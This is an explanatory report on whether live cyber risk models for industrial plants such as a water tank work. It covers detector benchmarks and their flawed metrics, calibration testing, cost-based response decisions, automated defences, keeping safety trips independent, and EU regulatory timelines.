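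The starting figure also affects whether the owner should spend anything. If an overflow costs $1 million and isolating the trip costs $10,000, isolation is not worth buying at the assumed break-in rate of 0.9% a year, because it saves only about $190 a year, or $1,900 over ten years. If attackers get in ten times as often, it saves about $19,000 over ten years, which is more than it costs. The evidence from 2026 makes the higher rate more plausible, but none of the sources of attack probabilities is precise enough to distinguish between rates that differ by a factor of ten.

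## Have these models been shown to work?

An owner who is offered a live risk model for the tank can ask for evidence that the detectors notice attacks, that the stated probabilities match how often attacks happen, and that operators who see the probabilities make better decisions. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on detection, few tests of the probabilities and almost no tests of the decisions. A detector that notices most attacks may still give far more false alarms than the risk model assumes, which could make the probabilities wrong. Even accurate probabilities are useful only if they change what people do.

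### The test sets

Researchers usually test detectors on public recordings from testbeds, which are small plants built for experiments. The figures for the three best-known sets come from *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026).

| Test set | Process | Variables | Normal recording | Test recording | Share of test readings under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water treatment | 51 | 7 days | 4 days | 12.1% |
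| WADI | Water distribution | 123 | 14 days | 2 days | 5.8% |
| HAI | Boiler, turbine and water treatment, with simulated power generation | 86 | About 10 days | About 3 days | 4.0% |

A detector learns normal operation from the first recording, gives each reading in the second an anomaly score, and flags readings whose score passes a threshold. Researchers staged all of the roughly 100 attacks in the three sets. WADI can take its water from SWaT, so the plants behind these sets are not fully separate.

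Much of the field relies on this small base. *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues, 2023) analysed 609 papers that proposed industrial intrusion detectors. The papers used an average of 1.3 datasets each, and plant operators rarely supplied real data. Researchers proposed 130 new detection approaches in 2021 alone, but the variety of datasets and measures makes it hard to tell which were improvements.

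Papers usually summarise a detector's performance with an F1 score. Precision is the share of flagged readings that come from an attack, recall is the share of attack readings that the detector flags, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The digital twin in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, from March 2026, scored 0.83 on SWaT and 0.62 on WADI. WADI was harder partly because three of its 15 attacks changed the readings by less than the normal noise.

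On SWaT, the twin's recall was 77%. Together with its F1 score, this implies a precision of about 91% and false alarms on about 1% of normal readings. Precision is that high only because attacks make up 12% of the test data. With the same error rates, precision would be below 1% at the tank's attack rate of 1 in 10,000.

### One flag, full credit

Many papers also alter the results before calculating F1. Under a protocol called point adjustment, a detector that flags a single reading during an attack gets credit for every reading in that attack. Proponents argue that an operator needs only one alert per attack.

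Suppose a recording of the tank has 1,000 readings, and 100 consecutive ones come from an attack. A real detector flags 60 of the attack readings and 10 normal ones. A random-number generator that flags 3% of readings will flag, on average, 3 attack readings and 27 normal ones. It has a 95% chance of flagging at least one attack reading, and if it does, point adjustment counts all 100 as detected.

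| | F1, no adjustment | F1, point adjustment | Composite F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine detector | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Random flags | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

The same thing happens on the real test sets. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) gave the readings random scores. With point adjustment, the random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI. Without it, they reached 0.216 and 0.109, the same as flagging every reading.

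*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite score, shown in the last column of the table, when one warning per attack is enough. This score counts recall by attack but precision by reading, so the random flags no longer get an inflated score. It still gives full credit for an alert in the last minute of an attack, which is too late if a tank overflows after 1.5 hours. Some researchers therefore count an attack as detected only if the alert comes within a set time of the attack's start.

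The newer measures can still give misleading results. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them on random detectors. With one attempt, a random detector could not easily get a good score on any of them. But one popular measure, which scores how close in time each flag is to an attack, failed when Lyu reported the best of several attempts. With only three attempts, random scores came within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the test series. Scores on measures built from precision and recall at many thresholds barely changed. A research team that trains dozens of versions of a detector and publishes the best one is doing something similar, often without meaning to mislead anyone.

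### When normal operation changes

In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared five published detectors on all three sets without point adjustment. They converted each detector's errors into a common score and calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5.

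| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN (neural network) | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| FuSAGNet (neural network) | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| TranAD (neural network) | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| NSIBF (neural network with a Bayesian filter) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GeCo (process model derived from data) | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

A different detector performed best on each dataset, and NSIBF, the best on WADI, was the worst on HAI. An owner therefore can't choose a detector for a new plant from results on one testbed.

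A detector with a good AUC can also have a high false-alarm rate, and a risk model needs that rate. Shi and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that 1% of the normal training readings exceeded it. On SWaT's test recording, four of the five detectors then flagged 78–80% of the normal readings, because normal operation had changed since training. The fifth, GeCo, flagged 1.3%. It is designed to build a model of the process that engineers can read (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *GeCos Replacing Experts*).

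An alarm that sounds on 78% of normal readings has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.3, even if the detector catches every attack. One such alarm would raise the tank's probability of compromise from 0.01% to 0.013%, whereas the intended false-alarm rate implies a rise to 0.9%.

Recalculating the threshold from recent readings largely fixed NSIBF, which then detected 71% of attack readings with false alarms on 3.3% of normal ones, a likelihood ratio of about 22. It did little for GDN, whose ratio was only 1.6. Refitting GDN's entire model of normal operation worked better, giving a ratio of 27. But one SWaT attack lasts ten hours, and a detector that keeps updating can learn to treat part of it as normal.

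Shi and colleagues found a less obvious problem on HAI when they compared two ways of scoring the same detector's errors, aiming for false alarms on 0.5% of normal readings.

| Scoring rule | AUC | Attack readings caught | Actual false-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common score | 0.89 | 72% | 2.19% | 33 |
| Detector's usual score | 0.84 | 38% | 0.51% | 75 |

The rule with the better AUC produces alarms that are weaker evidence. A risk model that assumed the intended 0.5% would overstate the strength of that evidence more than fourfold.

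### New attacks and new plants

The detectors in that comparison learn only what normal operation looks like. Other detectors learn from labelled examples of attacks and can fail badly when an attack is new. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) tested three such classifiers on gas pipeline data, leaving types of attack out of the training data. For some of these unknown types, the detection rate dropped to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

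Moving a detector to another site can reduce its performance as much. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four small models on traffic from one industrial network and ran them on two others without retraining (*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*). F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.18–0.28 on one network and 0.09–0.13 on the other.

These scores understate the problem for a risk model. On the second network, a decision tree caught 98% of the attack traffic but also flagged about 99% of the normal traffic, so an alarm was no evidence of an attack. The other three models flagged a larger share of normal traffic than of attack traffic, so an alarm from them was slight evidence against an attack. The highest likelihood ratio on either network was about 1.8.

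The models had learned a shortcut, relying mainly on broad categories of port, the number that directs network traffic to a particular program. The tree relied most on traffic with no destination port, which made up 40.5% of attack traffic in the training network but less than half a percent in the other two. The test was severe because the models could use only 16 shared features, and one network lacked four of them. Detectors with richer data may transfer better.

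Retraining on local data helped some models. With 14,805 labelled samples from the first new network, the decision tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64, while one neural network never improved. A plant that has never detected an attack has no labelled attacks to use for retraining.

Wang (2026), in *Medoid Prototype Alignment for Cross-Plant Unknown Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, reports better results without labels. The method matches typical operating states in the old plant to those in the new one. It reached an average F1 of 0.84 when moved between a gas system and a water tank system, compared with 0.14 to 0.40 for ordinary classifiers. However, the test covered only four tasks on two small systems, and the method adapted to traffic that already contained attacks from the system it was moved to, so the results don't justify expecting 0.84 at a working plant.

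A detector that keeps learning might avoid these failures. *Adaptive anomaly detection for identifying attacks in cyber-physical systems*, a review published in September 2025, gathered 397 papers on such detectors and analysed 65 in detail. Most addressed either updating the model or processing data quickly, and few addressed both. A live risk estimate needs both, because a detector that updates only overnight is out of date during the day, and a fast one that never updates ends up failing like the four on SWaT. The review also lists measuring the detector's uncertainty as work still to do.

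Language models have not yet removed the need for tuning. In *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026), a team at RWTH Aachen University tested a detector based on a language model. Covering all of SWaT at once took more memory than a 96-gigabyte computer had, and on separate parts of the process the detector raised alerts almost constantly, according to Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*.

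### How researchers have tested risk models

Researchers can test attack detectors on shared datasets, but no recorded data contains the correct answers for a risk model, which estimates how likely an attack is and what it would do. *Cyber Risk Assessment for Cyber-Physical Systems* (AlHarmali, Ali and colleagues, 2024) examined how researchers had tested 28 risk assessment methods published from 2014 to 2023.

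| How the researchers demonstrated the method | Methods |
|---|---|
| Case study based on a simulation or testbed | 15 |
| Case study based on the researchers' own knowledge | 10 |
| Application to a real system | 3 |

Researchers had demonstrated 89% of the methods only on case studies. The teams that worked on real systems assessed each one once and never checked whether the risks they had identified came about. AlHarmali and colleagues looked for tests of validity (whether the results match the true risk) and reliability (whether repeating the assessment, or giving the same data to other experts, produces the same result). They found no method that had been tested thoroughly for either. Most papers showed only that the method could be carried out.

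They also found that 75% of the methods had no software, which rules out live updating. Half relied on a single source of threat information. Some treated the chance of exploiting a weakness as the chance of an attack, although an attacker may exploit a weakness and still do no harm.

These percentages describe 28 papers that AlHarmali and colleagues selected, so the 89% can't represent the whole field. Their search found 1,329 publications, of which 275 met the criteria. From these they took the 14 they judged to contribute most from 2022 and 2023, and another 14 from the previous eight years, without explaining how they ranked them. Even if the 28 were a random sample, finding no thoroughly tested method among them would be compatible with about one in ten methods in the field having been thoroughly tested.

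The criteria also excluded methods that repeat published standards, which are the methods plants mostly use. The search covered only academic databases, so it would have missed companies' private tests. The list omits the reactor model by Zhang and colleagues and the Ohio State group's nuclear work, although both fall within the period. Including them would probably not have changed the main finding, since neither team compared its risk estimates with later events at a working plant.

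*Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, a larger review by Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues, covers 92 papers and reaches a similar view of methods for automated factories. They add that a validation can become outdated, because factories increasingly change what a production line does by updating its software, and each update may create a system that nobody has assessed. They also call the reliability analysis of AI components an entirely open question.

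### Testing a probability when attacks are rare

A model is well calibrated if, for example, attacks are under way in about 10% of the cases to which it gives a 10% probability. The reactor, feedwater and power-grid models were run on simulations, emulated networks or staged events, with no reported comparison of their probabilities with how often attacks were under way. The tank's assumed rate is one compromise in 114 years, so the owner could never make this comparison from the tank's own record.

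The owner can instead test the model on events that happen often and come before an attack, such as an unauthorised login to the plant network. For example, a utility with 100 tanks could have the model forecast every week for a year whether staff will find such a login at each site.

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Logins expected | Logins found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 40 | 44 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 90 |
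| 20% | 200 | 40 | 78 |

The 1% forecasts are about right. The 5% and 20% forecasts should have been about 9% and 39%, and the differences are much too large to be due to chance.

A scoring rule turns such a record into one number. The most common is the Brier score, where pᵢ is the forecast, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

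Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. The plain difference between p and o is not a proper rule. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), so whenever q is below one half, the best strategy is to forecast zero. For rare attacks, a vendor judged by that rule would do best by selling a model that never warns anyone.

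The utility's model scores 0.0350. Correcting its forecasts to 1.1%, 9% and 39% would lower the score to 0.0333. A model that gave every site the average rate of 4.1% every week would score 0.0391. It would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which site to check, so a test should measure both calibration and the ability to tell sites apart.

For very rare events, the Brier score hardly distinguishes one forecast from another. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, gives a penalty of −ln p when the event happens. The penalty is 13.8 for a model that gave an attack a 1 in a million chance and 9.2 for one that gave it a 1 in 10,000 chance, but this difference appears only after an attack. Good forecasts of logins also don't test a model's predictions of later steps, such as whether an intruder who gets in can take over the pump's controller.

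Staged attacks can test some of those steps, because the people running them know when an attack is under way. If a red team hired by the owner attacks the tank's controller 30 times and a detector catches 27 of the attacks, the true detection rate is probably between 73% and 98%. That puts the likelihood ratio of an alarm between 73 and 98 if the false-alarm rate is exactly 1%. Estimating the false-alarm rate takes a much longer record. Even if the detection rate is exactly 90%, ten false alarms in 1,000 normal hours are compatible with a likelihood ratio from 49 to 188. After 10,000 hours, or 14 months, with false alarms at the same rate, the range narrows to between 74 and 111, provided that they don't come in clusters.

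An exercise also changes how common attacks are. If staged attacks fill 30 of 1,000 hours, the model's usual starting probability of 0.01% is wrong for that period and will make its estimates look far too low. The evaluator should set the starting probability to 3%. One alarm should then raise the estimated probability of an attack to about 74%, and the evaluator can check whether roughly 74% of the hours with alarms contained staged attacks.

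The closest published example for industrial plants is the Ohio State classifier, which correctly labelled 33 staged events. Its evaluation checked whether the most probable label was correct, but not whether the probabilities were accurate. Jang and colleagues did check a stated error rate in their approval test for learned controllers, and found that the rate held only under the conditions the owner had specified.

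Another test is to give the same plant to independent assessors. Simple agreement can mislead here as well. Suppose two teams each rate 80 of 100 scenarios "low" and 20 "high", and agree on 74. If they had rated at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance:

κ = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so the teams barely agree. Ball and Watt's assessors of leisure hazards also differed widely. The modelling tool TRADES, however, reproduced a published matrix almost exactly. High agreement doesn't prove that an assessment is right, since two teams may rely on the same mistaken threat report.

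AlHarmali and colleagues recommend comparing the original assessment with a new one after an identified risk occurs. That would show whether the team had foreseen the route and the damage, but it would do little to test the estimated probability, because one overflow is compatible with an estimate of either 1% or 20%.

Sensitivity analysis can be done without any attacks. The analyst varies each input over its plausible range and records how much the result changes. If the attacker can disable the trip in 1 case in 10, the tank's model estimates that attacks cause 2.1 overflows per 10,000 years. The table shows how this estimate changes when one input at a time is divided or multiplied by three.

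| Input | Value in the model | Overflows per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of new compromises | 1 in a million per hour | 0.7 to 6.4 |
| Operator's mean response time | 1 hour | 0.1 to 5.8 |
| Chance that the attacker disables the trip | 1 in 10 | 0.8 to 6.0 |
| Chance that the trip fails by itself | 1 in 100 | 2.0 to 2.5 |

A few timed drills could improve the estimate a great deal, while more testing of the trip's ordinary reliability would hardly improve it. But the method can only vary what is in the model, so if the analyst forgot a vendor's remote connection, every row would leave it out.

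### Whether decisions improve

To find out whether a live figure helps, a utility could run the same drill with and without it and compare how often the tank would have overflowed and how much filling time the crews lost to needless shutdowns. Suppose that 22% of responses are late without the figure, and that the figure halves this rate. Showing the difference reliably would take about 175 drills with the figure and as many without it. A single plant can't run that many, but a group of utilities with a shared simulator might.

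Published studies have not gone that far. The Ohio State team used simulated operators to compare its game strategy with fixed response rules, and Aljumaily and colleagues used invented costs to compare response policies. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's method for testing how grid operators use software recommendations could support a real comparison, since it puts people in a replica control room.

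### Ranking options without exact probabilities

Modellers can reply that this standard is too high, because a model can rank two protections correctly even if its probabilities are wrong. For example, isolating the tank's safety trip reduced the risk of overfilling more than making the trip ten times more reliable, whatever the attack rate. The ranking held because attacks were the only cause of overfilling, so the uncertain attack rate affected both options equally.

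Ordinary faults can also overfill a tank. Suppose a stuck valve or a software error starts dangerous filling once in ten years, and operators respond as they do to an attack. A more reliable trip then prevents overflows from faults as well as attacks, while isolation helps only against attackers.

| Rate of new compromises | Overflows prevented per 10,000 years by isolating the trip | Overflows prevented per 10,000 years by a more reliable trip |
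|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the assumed rate | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Assumed rate | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Ten times the assumed rate | 19 | 3.6 |

Which option is better now depends on the attack rate, the least certain number in the model. At the assumed rate, the two options are almost equal. A ranking is also unreliable if attackers would respond differently to the two protections, or if the analyst knows much more about one than the other.

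Rankings of detectors are no more stable. When Hakim and colleagues balanced the numbers of attack and normal samples, as many studies do, all four models seemed to do better on the second new network than on the first. With attacks at their natural frequency, all four did worse on the second. An owner can check a ranking by repeating the comparison across the plausible range of each uncertain input. If the same option ranks first throughout, the choice doesn't depend on the exact probability.

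## What should a plant do with a live risk figure?

A live probability of compromise is useful if it changes what somebody does. Suppose that an overflow of the tank costs €1 million, and that switching the pump to manual control costs €5,000 in staff time and lost filling. An attacker can disable the safety trip in 1 case in 10, so 2.4% of compromises lead to an overflow. Assume for now that the switch always prevents it. The expected loss from leaving the pump on automatic is

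P(compromise) × P(overflow | compromise) × cost of an overflow

After alarms from two independent detectors, the probability of compromise is 45% and the expected loss is about €10,900, so the switch is worth its cost. If a faulty gateway causes nine in ten false alarms, the probability after the same two alarms is 0.9% and the expected loss is about €220, so the switch is not worth its cost.

The switch breaks even when the probability of compromise is 5,000 / 24,300, or about 21%. If the gateway causes just over 2% of the false alarms, the probability after two alarms falls below that, and they no longer justify the switch. The detectors would then raise a joint false alarm about every four months, compared with every 14 months if they were independent, and the owner might need a couple of years of records to notice the difference. Even two independent alarms can be too little to justify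 the switch if the starting probability is low. In the hour-by-hour model, the probability going into the hour after a quiet day is about one in a million, and two independent alarms would raise it to less than 1%.

The plant could look for a cheaper action. Suppose that stopping the pump for a few minutes while somebody reads the local gauge costs €100 and also prevents the overflow.

| Free volume | Overflow after a compromise | Break-even for the €5,000 switch | Break-even for the €100 pause |
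|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cubic metres | 6.6% | 8% | 0.15% |
| 30 cubic metres | 2.4% | 21% | 0.4% |
| 60 cubic metres | 0.5% | 92% | 1.8% |

With 30 cubic metres free, pausing is worthwhile whether the probability of compromise is 45% or 0.9%, so the operator can order a pause without knowing whether the detectors share a fault. If the gauge reading detected only 80% of compromises, the break-even probability would rise from 0.4% to 0.5%, which is still too low to change the decision.

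The same calculation can also show that an action is not worth taking. If the attacker can't reach the safety trip, only 0.22% of compromises lead to an overflow, and the switch saves about €2,200 even when the attack is certain. The owner would still want to remove the intruder, because the calculation includes only the overflow, not the other things an intruder could do. Multiplying probability by loss also hides how bad the worst case is, so a small utility that couldn't survive an overflow should act at a lower probability.

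### Why a plant can't respond like an office

When an office computer is infected, the security team can disconnect it, wipe it and restart it from a clean copy, and the employee loses a day's work. In a plant, the infected computer may be the one keeping the process within its limits. If the team disconnects the tank's controller from the network, the operator can no longer see the level on the screen, while the pump keeps following the attacker's program. Stopping the pump for too long could leave customers without water.

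Switching to manual filling also carries a risk. If an operator filling the tank by hand forgets to stop in time once in 500 times, that adds €2,000 to the expected cost of the switch and raises the break-even probability from 21% to 29%.

Simulations in *BALLAST* show that a careless defence can do harm. They test moving target defence, which keeps changing the network addresses of a plant's devices so that an intruder can't map them. In the simulated SWaT water treatment testbed, changing the addresses every minute without regard to the process pushed the water's pH out of its safe range 16 times in 25 hours, whereas the pH stayed in range with no defence. The damage came mostly from bad timing, because a command lost while a valve is moving leaves the valve in the wrong position until the controller's next cycle.

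### Searching for the best set of countermeasures

A real plant has many possible responses, and each one affects the others. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Real-Time Incident Mitigation in Critical Infrastructure* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) describes a five-step framework that searches through these responses during an incident.

1. An analyst draws a Bayesian network of the plant's equipment, its weaknesses and the hazards that could follow, and stores it in a standard engineering file format so that staff can edit it during an attack.
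2. The program gives each weakness an exposure, meaning the probability that an attack on it succeeds. For a catalogued weakness it takes the highest of the EPSS and LEV figures, or 100% if the weakness is on CISA's list of those already exploited.
3. The program also gives each node an impact figure. It then uses evidence, such as an alert that somebody has exploited a weakness, to calculate the probabilities that the attack will succeed and that its effects will be severe.
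4. An optimiser tries thousands of sets of countermeasures. It looks for those that best combine a low chance of a successful attack, a low chance of severe impact and high availability, meaning that the plant keeps running. Each countermeasure can itself cause a failure, as a faulty software patch might, which lowers availability. The optimiser keeps every set that no other set beats on one aim without doing worse on another.
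5. The program repeats the search up to 100 times and ranks the weaknesses by how strongly the best sets treat them. A team with time for only two fixes would start at the top.

Huang and colleagues applied this to three attacks. The first two columns of figures come from the initial calculation.

| Case | Attack succeeds | Severe impact | What the search recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar inverters (hypothetical attack) | 25.6% | 91.5% | Start with four weaknesses at the entry points |
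| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 (reconstructed) | 87.5% | 23.9% | Treat all 11 weaknesses almost fully |
| Railway signalling (hypothetical attack) | 12.6% | 100% | Treat all eight weaknesses almost fully |

In the Ukrainian case, the best set cut the chance of a successful attack to 14.9%, but the chance of severe impact was still 29% and availability was only 68%. In the railway case, availability was below 50% and the chance of severe impact was about 76%. The first railway calculation gives the attack a 12.6% chance of success, but with most of the sets the optimiser found, the chance is near 100%. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

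In the railway case, a search of 10,000 sets took about four and a half minutes. Three searches took 15 minutes one after another and just over five minutes in parallel. One search would fit easily into the 1.5 hours before the tank overflows. The ranking from 100 searches would take nearly three hours even with three running at a time, so the tank's owner would need more processors or fewer searches.

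The inputs are weaker than the search. For a weakness that isn't in the catalogue, the program multiplies four CVSS ratings and blends the product with a prior guess of 50%. The guess gets 16 times as much weight as the ratings, so every uncatalogued weakness gets an exposure between 47% and 50%, however easy or hard it is to exploit. All eight weaknesses in the railway case are uncatalogued. The narrow spread of the result comes from the confidence Huang and colleagues assigned to the guess, though they read it as a reason for confidence.

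The impact figure for a piece of equipment is the share of the network's nodes that it leads to directly. In the tank's network, the pump command leads only to the overflow, so it would score lower than the controller, which leads to the pump command and both detectors. This share measures how connected a component is but not how much harm it can do. The physical simulations that calculate the chance of an overflow would be a better source for the impact figure.

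Huang and colleagues built all three attacks from published reports and one author's experience of railway systems. They used no live data, involved no operators and ran nothing at a plant. The case studies show that the search finishes quickly and produces a ranking, but not that following the ranking would have limited the damage. An operator would also need help turning a recommendation to mitigate a weakness with probability 0.99 into an instruction such as "unplug the vendor's modem".

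### Software that responds by itself

Some researchers want software to take the action as well as recommend it. Vaddi and colleagues trained a program to defend the reactor feedwater system that the Ohio State group had modelled as a game with 16 states. The program plays both attacker and operator. For every state and every pair of moves, it stores an estimate Q of each player's long-run reward and revises it after each simulated move:

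new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × [reward now + γ × Q of the best play in the next state]

α (0.4) is the weight of the newest experience, and γ (0.8) discounts later rewards. "Best play" means a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player moves first and the other gives its best reply. The program trained on 500,000 simulated attacks and chose its moves at random in the first 100,000.

The reactor operator has an option similar to the tank's €5,000 switch. If the attacker may be about to falsify the sensors, the operator can stop using them and rely on an approximate mathematical model of the plant, which the study assumes nobody can attack. The model is less accurate, so the chance of core damage in each stage rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3.3 in 100,000. With core damage valued at $10 billion, the expected loss per stage rises from $100,000 to $334,000, compared with $10 million if a component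 is compromised. Over a single stage, switching to the model lowers the expected loss if the attacker would otherwise have more than about a 2.4% chance of taking over the sensors.

The program learned to make that switch in normal operation when the operator moves first. When the attacker moves first, it learned to predict an attack on the main computer and respond by moving to the backup. The recommended action depended on who moved first in 6 of the 14 states where the operator has a choice, and during a real attack the operator may not know who that was.

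Vaddi and colleagues judged the learned strategies logical but did not test them against other responses. They assumed that every move succeeds, that the operator always knows the plant's state and the attacker's rewards, and that nobody can undo a switch during the attack. They propose using digital twins for training, but this program learned from a table of probabilities, without a physical simulation of the reactor.

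*BALLAST* (October 2026) uses a digital twin to check each defensive action before the plant takes it. A learned policy proposes a change of network addresses. The twin forecasts water levels and pH for the next ten seconds, and a separate rule, the shield, rejects the change if the forecast comes too close to the edge of the safe range. The shield also rejects changes that would take more than 50 milliseconds to install. When the shield approves a change, the old and new addresses both work for about 16 milliseconds so that messages already on their way can arrive.

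The researchers ran each method 50 times for half an hour on the simulated plant and separately measured how often an intruder's probes reached a real device.

| Method | Probes that reached a device | Control messages lost | Times pH left its safe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.5% | 0% | 0 |
| New addresses every minute, no check | 35.2% | 12.3% | 16 |
| Learned policy, no check | 12.4% | 5.9% | 5 |
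| Learned policy with the twin's check | 14.8% | 0.08% | 0 |

The shield weakens security slightly because it blocks about one change in ten, and each blocked change helps the intruder. But with the shield, the process ran almost as steadily as it did with no defence. When the researchers removed the shield from their design, the plant left its safe range eight times.

Fifty runs without a violation cover only 25 hours of operation, so the true rate could still be about 1,000 violations a year, although a violation here means crossing an alarm limit for a second or more, which is far from an accident. The difference between five violations and none narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The researchers didn't test whether the twin is needed. A simple rule that allows changes only while the process is near its set point might do as well, since the disturbance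 lasts only tens of milliseconds.

The whole test ran in software. On some commercial network switches, new addresses can take effect up to 400 milliseconds after the switch reports that they have, so the twin would approve a change at the wrong moment. The researchers expect the first results with physical controllers in early 2027. The defence slows down only an intruder who is still exploring, so one who already knows the address of the tank's controller could run the pump as before.

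Neither system uses a live risk figure. The reactor program assumes that the operator knows which components are compromised, and the address-changing defence runs all the time, whether or not anyone suspects an attack. They have yet to be combined with an uncertain probability, such as the tank's 45%.

### Acting alone or asking first

Speed is the main argument for letting software act without human approval. The defence in *BALLAST* takes about 22 milliseconds to decide on and install a change, and makes more than 22 changes an hour, so nobody could approve each one. AI models in one laboratory test reached an industrial control network in 16 minutes. The tank's operator takes an hour on average to respond and is too late in 22% of cases. Software that stopped the pump within a minute of a justified alarm would prevent nearly all of those late responses.

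The main argument against letting the software act automatically is false alarms. Suppose the software switched the tank to manual control whenever both detectors raised an alarm. If the detectors were independent, false alarms would trigger the switch about once in 14 months and cost about €4,400 a year. If the gateway caused nine in ten false alarms, they would trigger it every five days and cost about €394,000 a year. An attacker who discovered the rule could also trigger it to interrupt the water supply.

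CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. But an operator who gets the same approval request every five days, and finds each time that nothing was wrong, may stop checking. Automation bias makes this more likely.

A plant should decide which actions the software may take alone. An action suits automation if it causes little disruption, is easy to reverse and is safe when the alarm is false. The tank's software could pause the pump for ten minutes without approval, with a limit on pauses per day so that an attacker can't use them to cut off the supply. Switching to manual control or disconnecting the controller would need a person's approval. This arrangement would not suit a reactor or a chemical process that becomes dangerous when a pump stops.

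The owner also has to choose what happens if the operator doesn't reply. When the shield in *BALLAST* rejects a change, the plant carries on as before, which is safe because it only postpones a defensive measure. But carrying on is dangerous if an attacker is running the tank's pump, so the pump should stop by default after, say, half an hour without a reply.

A plant can give software more freedom in stages. The plan in *BALLAST* starts with 14 days in which the system only observes. The system then runs for 14 days with double the normal safety margin and half the maximum rate of changes, and any violation returns the plant to fixed addresses. It must complete 5,000 changes without a violation before it runs normally. The sequence is sensible, but that record is a weak guarantee because it is compatible with a violation rate of 0.06% per change, which would be over 100 violations a year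 at the normal rate of changes.

### Why the safety trip should stay out of it

The optimiser used by Huang and colleagues trades safety, security and availability against each other. In the railway case, its best sets improved availability more than they prevented the attack. Such trade-offs may be acceptable when choosing which weakness to fix first, but a limit that protects lives shouldn't be traded. The shield in *BALLAST* follows this principle. Its designers rejected a method that keeps the process within limits on average, because a single excursion can damage equipment.

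The tank's trip should therefore act on a fixed level, measured by its own sensor, whatever the risk model estimates. Suppose an engineer let the model relax the trip when the estimated risk was low, to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. An intruder who replayed readings from a quiet day would keep the estimated probability of compromise close to zero, and the trip would be relaxed during the attack. The chance that a compromise leads to an overflow would rise from 0.22% to 22%, because only the operator could stop it.

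The reactor study depends on the same separation. Its 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage after a compromise is the chance that the auxiliary feedwater system fails when the main one has already failed. If the attacker could also reach the auxiliary system, that figure and every loss calculated from it would be far too low.

The risk model can still read the trip's status, since a disabled trip makes an overflow much more likely, but it should have no means of changing the trip's limit or blocking its action. An engineer might also want the model to be able to stop the pump early, which is safer than letting it delay a stop. The model should do this through the ordinary controls, so that a fault in the model can't spread to the trip. Owners who want fewer shutdowns can use the risk figure to run the tank at a lower level, where the trip rarely has to act.

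### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act will regulate some of these systems as "high-risk", but those rules don't apply yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for high-risk uses in areas such as critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation, the date is now 2 August 2028. The postponed rules cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity.

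For a waterworks, the main question will be whether the AI is a safety component. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, the amended definition of that term no longer automatically covers features that only assist users or optimise performance, if their failure poses no danger. Machinery with AI components has to meet only the safety rules for its own sector. The Act's original recitals also exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. A program that only shows the tank's operator a probability of compromise would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, but they could well cover a learned controller that stops the pump to prevent an overflow.

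The EU's NIS2 directive, which works through national laws, already requires many operators in sectors such as water and energy to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents. It leaves the method to the operator, so it neither requires nor forbids a live risk model. The voluntary December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners warns that most international technical standards for AI were written for office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure demands.
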